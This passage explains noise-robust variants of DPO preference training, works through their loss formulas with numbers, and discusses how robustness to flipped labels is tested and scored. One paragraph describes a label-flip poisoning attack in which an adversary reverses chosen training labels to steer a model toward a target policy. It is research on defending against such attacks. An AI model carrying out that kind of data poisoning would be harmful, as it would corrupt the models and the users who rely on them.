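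cDPO's gradient weight is $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$, so with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it subtracts 0.1 from the weight of every pair. A pair with a margin of −3, whose label may be wrong, still has a weight of 0.85. The subtraction matters more for pairs that the model already orders as labelled, because their weight turns negative beyond a margin of 2.20 and training then reduces the margin.

DPO-PRO treats the preference probability itself as uncertain. It trains against the worst value in a permitted range and leaves the prompts, the responses and their frequencies unchanged. In a simple version of the idea, the true share may lie anywhere within $\delta$ of the recorded share $p$. Since $\ell(-m) - \ell(m) = m$, the worst case works out to

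$$p\,\ell(m) + (1-p)\,\ell(-m) + \delta\,|m|,$$

as long as the range stays between 0 and 1. The last term penalises confidence in either direction. With $\delta = 0.1$, the worst case for a 70:30 vote is 60:40, and the margin settles at 0.41. A 55:45 vote settles at zero, because the range then includes an even split. The mechanism suits near ties, but it depends on a recorded probability. When the only evidence is one label that the model contradicts, the worst case is that the label is right, and the weight is the same as DPO's.

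### rDPO corrects for an assumed flip rate

Robust DPO (rDPO), from Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, makes the same assumption as cDPO, random flips at a known rate, and draws the opposite conclusion from it. If flips have made the recorded votes look more evenly divided than people really are, the loss should undo that effect. It subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

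To find where this settles on votes that split $p$ to $1-p$, take the loss with weight $p$ and the same loss with $m$ reversed with weight $1-p$. Collecting the terms gives

$$q\,\ell(m) + (1-q)\,\ell(-m), \qquad q = \frac{p-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

rDPO behaves like DPO on votes that split $q$ to $1-q$. For a 70:30 vote and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $q = 0.6/0.8 = 75\%$, and the margin settles at $\text{logit}(0.75) = 1.10$. The correction is exact if the assumption holds. When 75% of people prefer the short answer and a tenth of all votes get reversed, 70% of the recorded votes favour it. If nobody made a mistake and 30% of people prefer the long answer, rDPO overstates the majority by five percentage points.

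The correction fails when the minority share is smaller than $\varepsilon$, because $q$ then exceeds 1 and the coefficient $1-q$ is negative. As $m$ grows, $\ell(m)$ approaches zero while $\ell(-m)$ grows without limit, so the total loss falls towards minus infinity. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a 95:5 vote has an effective target of 106%. In datasets with one label per pair, the target rises to 112.5%, because $p = 1$ for every pair. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this problem in their proofs by assuming bounded policies. In practice, short training runs and the influence of other pairs have to limit $m$ instead.

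The gradient weight is $\sigma(-m) + \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so rDPO pushes every pair harder than DPO does, by 0.125 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it more aggressive in the wrong direction on a flipped pair. Their defence is that the errors cancel on average. Suppose the model already orders a pair correctly with a margin of 3, and nine in ten labels for such pairs are right. The right labels push upward with weight 0.172 each and the wrong ones downward with 1.078, so the average push is

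$$0.9 \times 0.172 - 0.1 \times 1.078 = 0.047,$$

which equals DPO's weight on clean labels. The cancellation needs many similar pairs, and more of them as noise increases. According to the team's analysis, rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data as DPO on clean labels. That is 1.6 times as much at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as much at 40%.

A less aggressive way to use the same assumption is to minimise the negative log-probability of the recorded label itself, $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\sigma(-m)]$. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues don't use this loss because its average over noisy labels differs from the clean DPO loss. Yet on 70:30 votes it leads to the same 75% target, and it can't fall to minus infinity. Its weight on a pair with a margin of −3 is only 0.26.

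### Losses that discount or drop suspicious pairs

Dr. DPO, short for distributionally robustifying DPO, needs no flip rate. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, replace the average DPO loss with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log\Big(\text{average of } \sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\Big),$$

where the average runs over all pairs and $\beta'$ is a new setting, separate from DPO's $\beta$. The implicit assumption is that pairs the model fits badly are more likely to have wrong labels. Each pair's DPO gradient gets multiplied by $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$, divided by the average of that quantity.

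Plain DPO gives a suspicious pair at a margin of −3 twenty times the weight of a pair at a margin of 3. With $\beta' = 1$, the two pairs have equal weight, and with $\beta' = 0.5$, the suspicious pair has a twentieth of the other pair's weight. Very large values of $\beta'$ reproduce plain DPO.

The formula from Wu and colleagues reweights the data to give the recorded labels the highest likelihood, which favours pairs the model already fits. They describe this as optimising against worst-case pairs, the usual purpose of distributionally robust optimisation. A true worst case would instead put extra weight on the pairs with the highest losses, including the mislabelled ones.

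The reweighting also makes the model more confident about divided votes. When $\beta'$ is above 1, an unconstrained model's margin settles at $\text{logit}(p)/(1 - 1/\beta')$, or 1.69 for a 70:30 vote with $\beta' = 2$. At $\beta' = 1$ there is no finite optimum, so the margin keeps growing, as it would if the minority had not voted.

Robust preference optimisation (ROPO) combines a changed loss with outright removal of pairs. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, assume random flips at an unknown rate below one half. They add a bounded term to the DPO loss:

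$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\ell(m) + \frac{4\alpha^2}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\sigma(-m).$$

The second term is bounded, so a badly contradicted label can't dominate training. With $\alpha = 14$, the setting in the main experiments, the gradient weight is close to 1 for an undecided pair and falls to 0.39 at a margin of −3. It never drops below about 0.25 on contradicted pairs, because the DPO term still contributes to the gradient.

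Liang and colleagues prove that their added term, used alone, has the same optimum with or without random label flips. That optimum gives 100% to whichever response more than half of people prefer, so the size of the majority doesn't matter and noise can't change the result. The DPO term softens this slightly, and the researchers suggest that it might help to avoid discrimination against minorities. At $\alpha = 14$, the combined loss still turns a 70:30 vote into a margin of 3.0, which is equivalent to a 95:5 vote.

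After a round of training, ROPO discards the pairs with the highest losses, 20% of them in the main experiments. ROPO's loss is supposed to make flipped pairs easier to find. Liang and colleagues calculate that when 30% of labels are flipped and people really split 60:40, the DPO loss reliably separates a flipped pair from a clean one only if the model's probabilities are within four percentage points of their optimum. In a test on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with summaries, about 60% of the pairs with the highest losses were noisy under ROPO's loss, compared with 34% under DPO's, so ROPO still discarded about two good pairs for every three noisy ones.

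To recover useful prompts, ROPO has the model write new responses to the discarded ones. It pairs each new response with each of the two original responses, always labels the original as better, and keeps the candidate pair with the lowest loss. This adds the assumption that the model's new response is worse than the original.

### Losses that train on the opposite label

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed CompassDPO, first posted as wDPO, for safety training. It starts from the observation that a few pairs can dominate an update, and it adjusts each batch twice, once for the direction of the updates and once for their size.

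For direction, it mixes the observed and the reversed loss:

$$(1-w)\,\ell(m) + w\,\ell(-m).$$

Unlike cDPO's $\varepsilon$, the mixing weight $w$ differs between pairs, and most pairs have $w = 0$. The method ranks pairs by how much their loss would fall if the label were reversed. That drop equals $-m$, so it picks the pairs with the most negative margins. A function called sparsemax divides the mixing weight among a few of them, and the average $w$ in the batch can't exceed 0.3.

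In a batch of four pairs with margins of 2, 1, −0.5 and −3, the last pair gets $w = 1$ and the others get $w = 0$. The last pair's gradient weight changes from 0.95 to −0.05. The main effect of the reversal is to remove the large push towards the recorded label. The push the other way is small because the model already favours the other response.

CompassDPO limits the size of large losses by pulling the highest 30% in each batch down towards a threshold. If the threshold is treated as a constant, a pair with cap weight $\lambda$ keeps a share $1-\lambda$ of its gradient. Liu and colleagues call this soft capping and intend it to preserve what the model can learn from difficult pairs. With the default settings, however, $\lambda$ can average as much as 0.87 across the capped pairs when a batch's margins are balanced around zero, which leaves them with about 13% of their gradient on average.

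PLC-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, sorts the label of every pair as clean, flipped or tied at every training step. It assumes that a pair's margin, compared with those of other recent pairs, is evidence about the label. The steps below follow one pair with a margin of −0.5, at a point in training when the average margin and the standard deviation are both 0.5. They use the settings of the main experiments and assume equal values for the three starting weights, which the paper leaves out of its table of settings.

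1. **Compute the margin.** This is the ordinary DPO calculation. DPO would give the pair a weight of +0.62.
2. **Detach and standardise it.** The method copies the margin as a fixed number, so that the model can't lower its loss by changing how the method sorts the pair. It then updates a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, with each batch contributing 2% to the running mean and variance, and calculates $z = (m-\mu)/s$. For this pair $z = -2$.
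3. **Score the three states.** The scores are $z/0.55$ for clean, $-z/0.55$ for flip and $-|z|/1.15$ for tie, each plus the logarithm of its starting weight. A softmax turns them into weights that add up to one: here 0.1% clean, 99.5% flip and 0.5% tie, after rounding.
4. **Mix three losses with those weights.** A clean pair gets $\ell(m)$ and a flipped pair gets $\ell(-m)$. A tied pair gets $\log(1+e^{|m|})$, which is the larger of the other two and is smallest at a margin of zero.
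5. **Measure the confidence.** If $q$ is the largest of the three weights, confidence is $\left(\frac{q - 1/3}{2/3}\right)^{0.8}$. It is zero when the weights are equal and 0.99 here.
6. **Apply the schedule.** For the first 7% of training the correction strength is zero. It then rises to at most 0.85, so this pair's correction weight reaches $0.85 \times 0.99 = 0.84$.
7. **Blend and update.** The final loss is 84% mixed loss and 16% plain DPO. The pair's gradient weight is now about −0.22, so the update favours the response that the annotator rejected.

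As a side effect of the standardisation in step 2, the tie score peaks at the average margin ($z = 0$), not at a margin of zero. Suppose another pair in the same batch has a margin of zero, so the model shows no preference. Its $z$ is −1, and with equal starting weights it counts as 91% flipped and only 6% tied.

In Cho and colleagues' own measurements, responses of equal quality also looked more like reversed labels than like ties. When they inserted pairs with equal quality scores, the average flip weight on those pairs was 0.194, compared with 0.127 on ordinary pairs. The average tie weight was only slightly higher on the equal pairs, at 0.094 compared with 0.084.

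### What each method needs in advance

The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, with $\beta' = 1$ for Dr. DPO and $\alpha = 14$ for ROPO. The weights are only roughly comparable because the losses have different scales.

| Method | Treatment of a doubtful pair | Gradient weight at $m=-3$ | Margin on 70:30 votes | What the developer must set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 0.95 | 0.85 | $\beta$, as in every method |
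| IPO | Shrinks the margin | 7 | 0.20 | Nothing more |
| cDPO | Shrinks the margin | 0.85 | 0.66 | Flip rate |
| DPO-PRO | Shrinks the margin | 0.95 | 0.41 | A preference probability and its possible error |
| rDPO | Sharpens the vote | 1.08 | 1.10 | Flip rate, below one half |
| Dr. DPO | Discounts it, nearly drops it | 0.045 divided by the average $\sigma(m)$ | No finite optimum | $\beta'$ |
| ROPO | Discounts it, then may drop it | 0.39 | 3.0 before filtering | $\alpha$ and the share to discard |
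| CompassDPO | Reverses a few, caps the rest | Between −0.05 and 0.95 | Depends on the batch | Mixing limit, warm-up, size of the tail, cap strength |
| PLC-DPO | Reverses or neutralises it | Depends on recent margins | Depends on recent margins | Score temperatures, starting weights, correction strength, confidence exponent, warm-up, averaging speed |

Every loss whose result can be calculated leaves the necklace pair with a positive margin. An unconstrained model would therefore have the same implicit-reward accuracy on that pair under all of these losses, and only its confidence would differ. A real model's accuracy differs between losses because adjusting one pair also moves others, so a wrong label also affects correctly labeled pairs.

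Methods that don't take a flip rate as input still depend on an assumption about it. ROPO discards a fixed share of pairs regardless of how many are wrong, which Liang and colleagues list as a limitation. PLC-DPO's assumption is less obvious and comes from standardising margins, which always leaves some pairs well below the average. In one test with flips added to only 5% of the pairs, the flip weight was the largest of the three weights for 26% of all pairs.

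rDPO may need more than a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong. Liang and colleagues point out that it recovers the clean optimum only when the assumed error rate exactly equals the real one. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that this rate is known, but in practice they propose tuning it by cross-validation.

### Can a model check the labels it is learning from?

Dr. DPO, ROPO, CompassDPO and PLC-DPO all use the model's own margin to identify labels that may be wrong. If the model has learned something wrong, these methods will treat correct labels that contradict it as suspect. They then weaken or reverse the examples that could have corrected the mistake, which reinforces it. Cho and colleagues call this self-confirmation. It doesn't affect cDPO or rDPO in the same way, since they change every pair's weight by the same amount regardless of the margin.

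For Dr. DPO, Wu and colleagues describe $\beta' = 0.5$ as a conservative setting for noisy data. With that value, an unconstrained model trained on 70:30 votes moves towards the majority's answer only if its margin starts above −0.85. Below that threshold, the loss discounts votes that contradict the model so strongly that the 30% outweigh the 70%, and training moves the model further towards the minority's answer. Training normally starts at a margin of zero, which is above the threshold, but errors on similar pairs could push the margin below it. ROPO's loss has no such threshold, whatever the size of the majority, though its filter can still discard the votes needed to correct the model.

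How serious the problem is depends on the kind of error. Every margin starts at zero, so its evidence about a label comes entirely from other labels the model has learned from. Correct labels easily outweigh random mistakes. But if most annotators overrate long answers, the model will learn to do so too, and a careful annotator's vote for a better short answer will look like a flipped label. Reversal is the riskiest response, because reversing a correct label reinforces the bias, while discounting it only slows the correction.

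Cho and colleagues offer five safeguards against this: a frozen reference model, detached weights, running averages, a warm-up period and the confidence measure. The first three give limited protection. A frozen reference model gives a fixed point of comparison but no evidence about which labels are right. Detaching the weights breaks the loop only within a single update, because the next update sorts the pairs by the new margins. Running averages correct the scale of the margins but not their direction.

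The warm-up addresses the problem more directly. In ablation tests, PLC-DPO did slightly worse than plain DPO when the team removed both the warm-up and the confidence measure. Liu and colleagues report that CompassDPO can also do worse than DPO without a warm-up. They explain that early negative margins often reflect temporary fluctuations in training.

As a further safeguard, PLC-DPO caps the strength of its corrections. Even when it treats a label as certainly flipped, 15% of the loss still supports the recorded label, which stops the margin at −1.73. That limit is far off, because with the $\beta$ of 0.01 used in the experiments, the log-ratio would have to change by 173 to reach it.

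In the paper's diagnostics, the researchers flipped 20% of the labels to test whether the flip weights find real errors. The average flip weight was 0.473 on the flipped pairs and 0.197 on the others. The AUROC was 0.731, so a randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But there were four times as many unflipped pairs, so about 62% of the total flip weight fell on them, though some of their labels may already have been wrong.

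Extending PLC-DPO's warm-up from 7% to 30% of training barely changed the AUROC, which was 0.734, so early corrections apparently did not make many mistakes permanent. On 8,000 pairs with no added noise, the flip weight also predicted when a separate reward model would disagree with the label, with an AUROC of 0.779. This reward model did not learn from PLC-DPO's training run, but it could share biases with the labels or the policy.

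By contrast, flip weights identified flipped labels poorly in another test from the same paper, which Cho and colleagues call hard-pair corruption. When they flipped 5% of the labels, the AUROC was 0.293, well below chance, and flipped pairs had an average flip weight of 0.074, against 0.275 for the rest. The AUROC rose to 0.493 at 20% and 0.592 at 30%. The researchers caution that the unflipped pairs contain natural errors, so the flip markers are not a perfect record of which labels are wrong. Those errors could raise the flip weight of the unflipped pairs, but they don't by themselves explain why it was so low for the flipped ones. The model's margins may already have contradicted the original labels of many hard pairs, so that flipping those labels made them agree with the margins. The method would then have trusted the altered labels because they matched what the model had already learned,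 whether or not that was right.

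## How is stability under label noise tested, and what can bias the test?

Researchers test stability by flipping some of the training labels on purpose, so they know which errors they added. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a 10% increase in flipped labels lowered win rates by 30%. How stable a method looks also depends on which labels the researchers flip, how they score the results and how carefully they tune each method.

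### The standard protocol

1. Take a preference dataset and set aside a test set whose labels stay unchanged.
2. Choose an injected flip rate $\eta$ and swap the chosen and rejected responses in that share of the training pairs.
3. Train every method on the same corrupted copy, starting from the same model.
4. Evaluate every trained model on the unchanged test pairs, or on its answers to a fixed set of prompts.
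5. Repeat for several flip rates, including zero.

Cho and colleagues used this protocol to test PLC-DPO at flip rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. Liu and colleagues tested CompassDPO by flipping 0% to 30% of the training labels in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a safety dataset. They measured the win rate and the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer.

Using the same corrupted copy of the data for every method prevents any method from getting an easier set of label flips. But a single copy may happen to suit one method, so experimenters should repeat the test with different random flips.

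The amount of data should also stay the same as the noise rate changes. In *One Goal, Many Challenges*, Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025) kept it constant in an experiment on harmfulness, but in one on length they fixed the number of biased pairs and varied the number of unbiased ones. Raising the biased share from 30% to 50% this way shrinks the dataset by 40%, so a worse result could come from the bias or the smaller dataset.

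### Which labels get flipped?

Most tests flip labels uniformly, so every pair has the same chance of being reversed. This favours rDPO, which corrects exactly this kind of noise, particularly if the experimenters also set its assumed noise rate to the true flip rate.

Real mistakes may follow a pattern. Suppose that everyone agrees on the better response in 1,000 pairs. It is the longer response in 750 pairs and the shorter one in 250. Flipping 200 labels gives an overall flip rate of 20%, but the flips can fall in different places:

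| Better response | Pairs | Correct labels after uniform flips | Correct labels if annotators overrate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 750 | 80% | 100% |
| Shorter | 250 | 80% | 20% |

With an assumed flip rate of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, rDPO treats a recorded share $p$ as $(p-0.2)/0.6$. After uniform flips, this turns 80% back into the correct 100%. With the length bias, the assumed rate still matches the overall flip rate, but the correction reduces the support for the better short answers from 20% to 0%.

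Afzali and colleagues tested biases of this kind. They describe the recorded preferences as a mixture,

$$p_{\text{recorded}} = \Big(1-\sum_i \eta_i\Big)\,p_{\text{true}} + \sum_i \eta_i\, p_{\text{bias},i},$$

where $\eta_i$ is the share of labels that follow bias $i$. To simulate a length bias, they picked UltraFeedback pairs with the largest differences in length and labelled the longer response as the winner. For harmfulness, they reversed the labels of pairs in which the rejected response was much more harmful according to a reward model.

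The share of biased pairs can be higher than the share of flipped labels, because the longer response is sometimes better anyway. When Afzali and colleagues combined the two biases, they created the length bias without flipping any labels, by adding pairs whose longer response had already won.

The measure of success can also bias the test if it favours the same trait as the biased labels. In the length test with 30% biased pairs, rDPO had the highest win rate, 57.0% against 36.2% for DPO, but it also wrote the longest answers, averaging 450 tokens against DPO's 407. The judge was GPT-4, and language-model judges can favour long answers, so the win rate alone can't show whether rDPO resisted the length bias or learned it.

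Xu and colleagues give each pair its own flip probability, which a small model estimates from the responses' lengths, their likelihoods and the size of the implicit margin. This allows for more mistakes on difficult pairs. But the estimate uses only the size of the length difference, so a label favouring the longer response gets the same flip probability as one favouring the shorter response, even though the first is much more likely to be wrong if annotators overrate length.

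Labelling mistakes may also depend on how close the two responses are. In Im and Li's model of uncertain judgements, labels are wrong far more often on near ties than on clear-cut pairs. Uniform flipping corrupts both kinds of pair at the same rate, so it produces more errors on clear-cut pairs than uncertain judgement would. Methods that look for labels contradicting the model's margin, such as PLC-DPO, find those errors more easily. PLC-DPO had trouble with flips on hard pairs.

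Researchers can also add **exact ties**, pairs whose responses have equal quality scores, and arbitrarily label one response the winner. Accuracy on these pairs is meaningless because neither response scores higher. Researchers can instead check whether the model's margin stays near zero and whether the arbitrary labels reduce accuracy on other pairs. People may still notice a difference between responses with equal scores.

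The harshest label flips are those chosen by an attacker. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who reverses up to $K$ labels to steer the model towards a chosen policy. Reversing a label changes the pair's gradient weight from $\sigma(-m)$ to $-\sigma(m)$, a change of exactly 1 whatever the margin $m$. In the simplified log-linear models that the paper analyses, the resulting shift in the gradient doesn't depend on the model's current parameters, so an attacker can work out in advance which flips will do the most damage. A model's performance under the same number of uniformly random flips is little guide to its performance under such an attack.

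### Zero injected noise is not zero noise

Im and Li cite an estimate that 25% to 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, are noisy, though some of those labels may reflect dissent rather than error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style overview, puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. Even at 5%, a dataset with no injected flips contains some wrong labels.

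If a share $\eta_0$ of the labels is wrong to begin with and the experimenters flip a random share $\eta$, the total share of wrong labels is

$$\eta_{\text{total}} = \eta_0(1-\eta) + (1-\eta_0)\eta.$$

The first term covers original errors that remain, and the second covers correct labels that the flips made wrong. With $\eta_0 = 25\%$, a quarter of the injected flips correct an original error, so injected rates of 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% produce total rates of 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%. The test therefore has no noise-free baseline, and the total rate rises by only 15 percentage points while the injected rate rises by 30.

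Errors already in the dataset also affect methods that need to know the flip rate. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes another robust loss, RW-DPO, gave rDPO and cDPO the true flip rate in its comparison. If that means the injected rate, as it usually does, it is correct only if the original dataset had no errors. With 25% original errors and 10% injected flips, rDPO would be given a rate of 10% when the total is 30%.

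### How to score stability

Researchers use several measures of stability, and they can favour different methods.

The **drop from a method's own clean score** is its score without injected flips minus its score with them. The **score against a fixed clean baseline** compares every noisily trained model with one model trained on the original labels, usually with DPO. Suppose two invented methods have these win rates against such a baseline:

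| | No injected flips | 30% injected flips | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 58% | 50% | 8 points |
| Method B | 44% | 42% | 2 points |

Method B has the smaller drop, but Method A produces the better model at both noise levels. A model that learns nothing from its labels would have a drop of zero. Comparing against the fixed baseline, however, mixes stability with general quality, because Method A's lead at 30% flipped labels comes entirely from its lead with no flipped labels.

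For DPO the two measures nearly coincide, since a clean DPO model should score about 50% against itself. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* reports that DPO's win rate against its clean version was 45.9% at 10% flips and 34.5% at 30%, so the drop at 30% is about 15.5 points. If a method scores above 50% with flipped labels, the reason may be that its loss also beats DPO on the original labels. Reporting the method's score without injected flips would show whether it does.

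The **worst result across datasets** shows whether a good average hides a failure. Cho and colleagues report the mean and the worst win rate over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. But the minimum is sensitive to chance. If all 57 true win rates were 50%, and the results were independent with a standard error of 5.6 points, the lowest result would be expected to be about 37%. Minimums are only comparable between methods tested on the same combinations.

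The **spread over random seeds** is the standard deviation of the results when experimenters repeat training with different random choices, such as the order of the pairs. Without it, small changes along a noise curve are hard to interpret. For example, in Afzali and colleagues' harmfulness test, cDPO's harmfulness score fell from 3.76 to 3.21 as the noise rate rose from 5% to 10%, then rose to 3.28 at 15%. More noise is unlikely to have made the model safer, so the drop is plausibly random variation.

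**Training-time signals** can show trouble before the final evaluation. Liu and colleagues look at gradient concentration, meaning how far a few pairs dominate an update. In a batch with margins of 2, 1, −0.5 and −3, DPO's gradient weights are 0.12, 0.27, 0.62 and 0.95, so the last pair supplies 49% of the total weight. (The full gradient also depends on how strongly each pair's margin responds to the model's parameters.)

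High concentration is a warning sign if the dominant pairs are mislabeled, but those pairs may instead be difficult and correctly labeled. CompassDPO is designed to reduce concentration, so low concentration shows that its mechanism is working but doesn't show that the resulting model is better.

### How accuracy declines with noise

Im and Li worked out how much random noise ordinary preference losses can tolerate. Their theory covers DPO, IPO and SLiC, a loss whose gradient is zero once a pair's margin reaches 1. They measure error as one minus implicit-reward accuracy on new, correctly labelled pairs.

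The theory uses a simplified task with two groups of prompts and two possible one-token responses, one correct for each group. The model represents each prompt as a vector of $d$ numbers, and each group's vectors cluster around a different direction. The parameter $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are, and $N$ is the number of training pairs.

For a limited number of training steps and clusters that are far enough apart, Im and Li prove that, with high probability, the error rate is at most

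$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right) \quad\text{as long as}\quad \eta \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right).$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $O(\cdot)$ omits another constant factor. The error bound doesn't depend on the noise rate $\eta$, so the guarantee is the same for any noise rate below the limit.

Random flips weaken the training signal without changing its average direction. At the start of DPO training, every pair has the same weight. If 30% of the labels are flipped, the correct labels contribute 0.7 of the original signal and the flipped ones subtract 0.3, leaving 40%. Chance differences between samples shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of pairs, so with enough data the remaining 40% is ample for training.

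The bound depends heavily on how tight the clusters are. With $d = 512$ and $\gamma = 2$, the exponential is about $e^{-102}$, practically zero. With $\gamma = 1/8$ it is 0.47, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. The factor $(2+\gamma)/\gamma$ also rises from 2 to 17, which lowers the noise limit. For loose or poorly separated clusters, the amount of data needed grows at least in proportion to $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\eta)^2\big)$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The dependence on noise is the same as in the analysis of rDPO.

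At $\eta = 1/2$ the labels are random, so the expected error is 50%. The error curve is nearly straight close to that point. Flipping 60% of the labels is equivalent to reversing every label and then flipping 40%, so the curve is symmetric about that point and has no curvature there.

Im and Li first checked these predictions on artificial data, with a small linear model and 100 runs per setting. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on two of Anthropic's persona datasets, which contain statements that a model with a particular trait would or would not endorse. They varied the flip rate from 0% to 50% in steps of five points and averaged each result over ten runs. For DPO, IPO and SLiC, accuracy started falling at a lower noise rate on "desire to remove safety precautions" than on "willingness to make acausal trades", whose two groups of statements are farther apart in the model's representation.

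Stability also varied between models. On the harder persona dataset, the distance between the groups' average vectors was 3.3 for Llama 3.2 3B, which was the least robust, 5.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 7.2 for the instruction-tuned 8B model, which was the most robust. A dataset that a model already separates well can therefore make every loss look stable, and two papers can report different stability for the same loss because they used different models. Im and Li suggest measuring the separation before training and using a robust loss such as Dr. DPO if it is low, but they didn't test any robust losses.

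The experiments support the theory for simple yes-or-no preferences, but ranking long answers to varied prompts is a different task. Im and Li also expect the theorem to apply when flip rates differ between pairs, with the average rate in place of $\eta$. This can fail when the mistakes are biased. In the length example above, the average flip rate is 20%, but 80% of the labels are wrong for pairs in which the shorter answer is better. More data of the same kind would only reinforce the mistake.

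### Did every method get the same tuning?

A new method can beat DPO because its developers tuned it more carefully. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tried to remove this advantage by comparing eight methods, each at the best setting they found. For each method, they usually tested at least six values of $\beta$ with up to four learning rates, which control the size of each update. All eight methods used supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training.

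This required changes to two methods, ORPO and ASFT, which normally combine supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization in one stage and have no $\beta$. On Llama 3.1 8B, moving supervised fine-tuning into a separate stage raised ORPO's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. Adding a tuned $\beta$ further raised the win rate on TL;DR summaries, by 7 points for ORPO and 43 for ASFT.

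Gorbatovski and colleagues then separated two features of the losses. The first is the score a loss uses for each response, either its probability relative to a reference model or its odds under the trained model. This made no consistent difference. The second is whether the loss is **pairwise**, which means it depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, or **pointwise**, which means it pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down separately. Pairwise losses often did better:

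| Method | Type | Arena-Hard win rate, Llama 3.1 8B | Average maths score, Qwen 2.5 7B | Average maths score, Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1% | 30.0% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5% | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 20.9% | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3% | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1% | 28.6% | 30.8% |
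| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2% | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 13.5% | 29.0% | 30.8% |

On the two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise method on these measures. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether the Llama 3.1 8B result could be chance by comparing all 70 ways of splitting the eight methods into two groups of four. The actual split gave the most extreme result, which would happen with a probability of 1 in 70 (0.014) if the type of loss made no difference. The two groups overlapped on Qwen 2.5 7B, and results were mixed on Llama 3.2 3B. On TL;DR, seven of the eight methods had win rates between 90% and 93%.

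The proposed explanation is that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity. Raising both responses' scores by the same amount changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one, so a model trained with a pointwise loss also has to learn the right overall score level for each prompt. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this matters most on tasks of intermediate difficulty, and small simulations support the idea.

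The differences within the pairwise group are unclear. SimPO leads DPO by 2.5 points on Arena-Hard, which is small given that the confidence intervals extend almost two points either side of each score. The robust losses based on the implicit margin are also pairwise, so the pairwise advantage is no reason to prefer one of them to DPO. The study didn't include cDPO, rDPO or any of the other noise-robust losses, and it didn't inject any noise.

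The tuning was not perfectly equal either. The team tried only one learning rate for SimPO on Llama 3.1 8B, and more values of $\beta$ for NCA than for DPO. They also used AlpacaEval 2 both to choose settings and to report results, and choosing the best of many runs on a benchmark inflates the score. To guard against lucky settings, they averaged the scores from each method's best three, and on Llama 3.1 8B every pairwise method still scored higher than every pointwise one. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days, which helps explain why few papers tune every competing method this thoroughly.

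An older comparison shows how uneven tuning can affect results. In *PORT: Preference Optimization on Reasoning Traces* (unrelated to the *PORT* by Zhu and colleagues), Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) trained Falcon2-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model, on steps from solutions to school maths problems. Each rejected response was the correct step with its digits randomly replaced, so the labels were almost free of error. On the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, DPO scored 58.91%, IPO 56.40%, ORPO 55.42% and KTO, which learns from responses individually labelled good or bad, 54.59%. Supervised fine-tuning alone scored 55.43%.

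Lahlou and colleagues concluded that the variants didn't improve on DPO even with extensive tuning. But they ran IPO and KTO only at the learning rate chosen for DPO, $8\times10^{-6}$, and varied only $\beta$. For ORPO they tried $8\times10^{-6}$, $8\times10^{-8}$ and $10^{-8}$, and the smallest worked best. That rate is 800 times lower than DPO's, so ORPO probably changed the model very little.

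Gorbatovski and colleagues later found that ORPO's best learning rates on Llama and Mistral were between $3\times10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-7}$, within a hundredfold range that Lahlou and colleagues did not test. The training setups differ, so those rates might not have been best for Falcon, but without tests in that range the comparison is inconclusive. Lahlou and colleagues also chose their settings by accuracy on the GSM8K test set, so their reported scores are probably somewhat too high.

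### Tuning when labels are noisy

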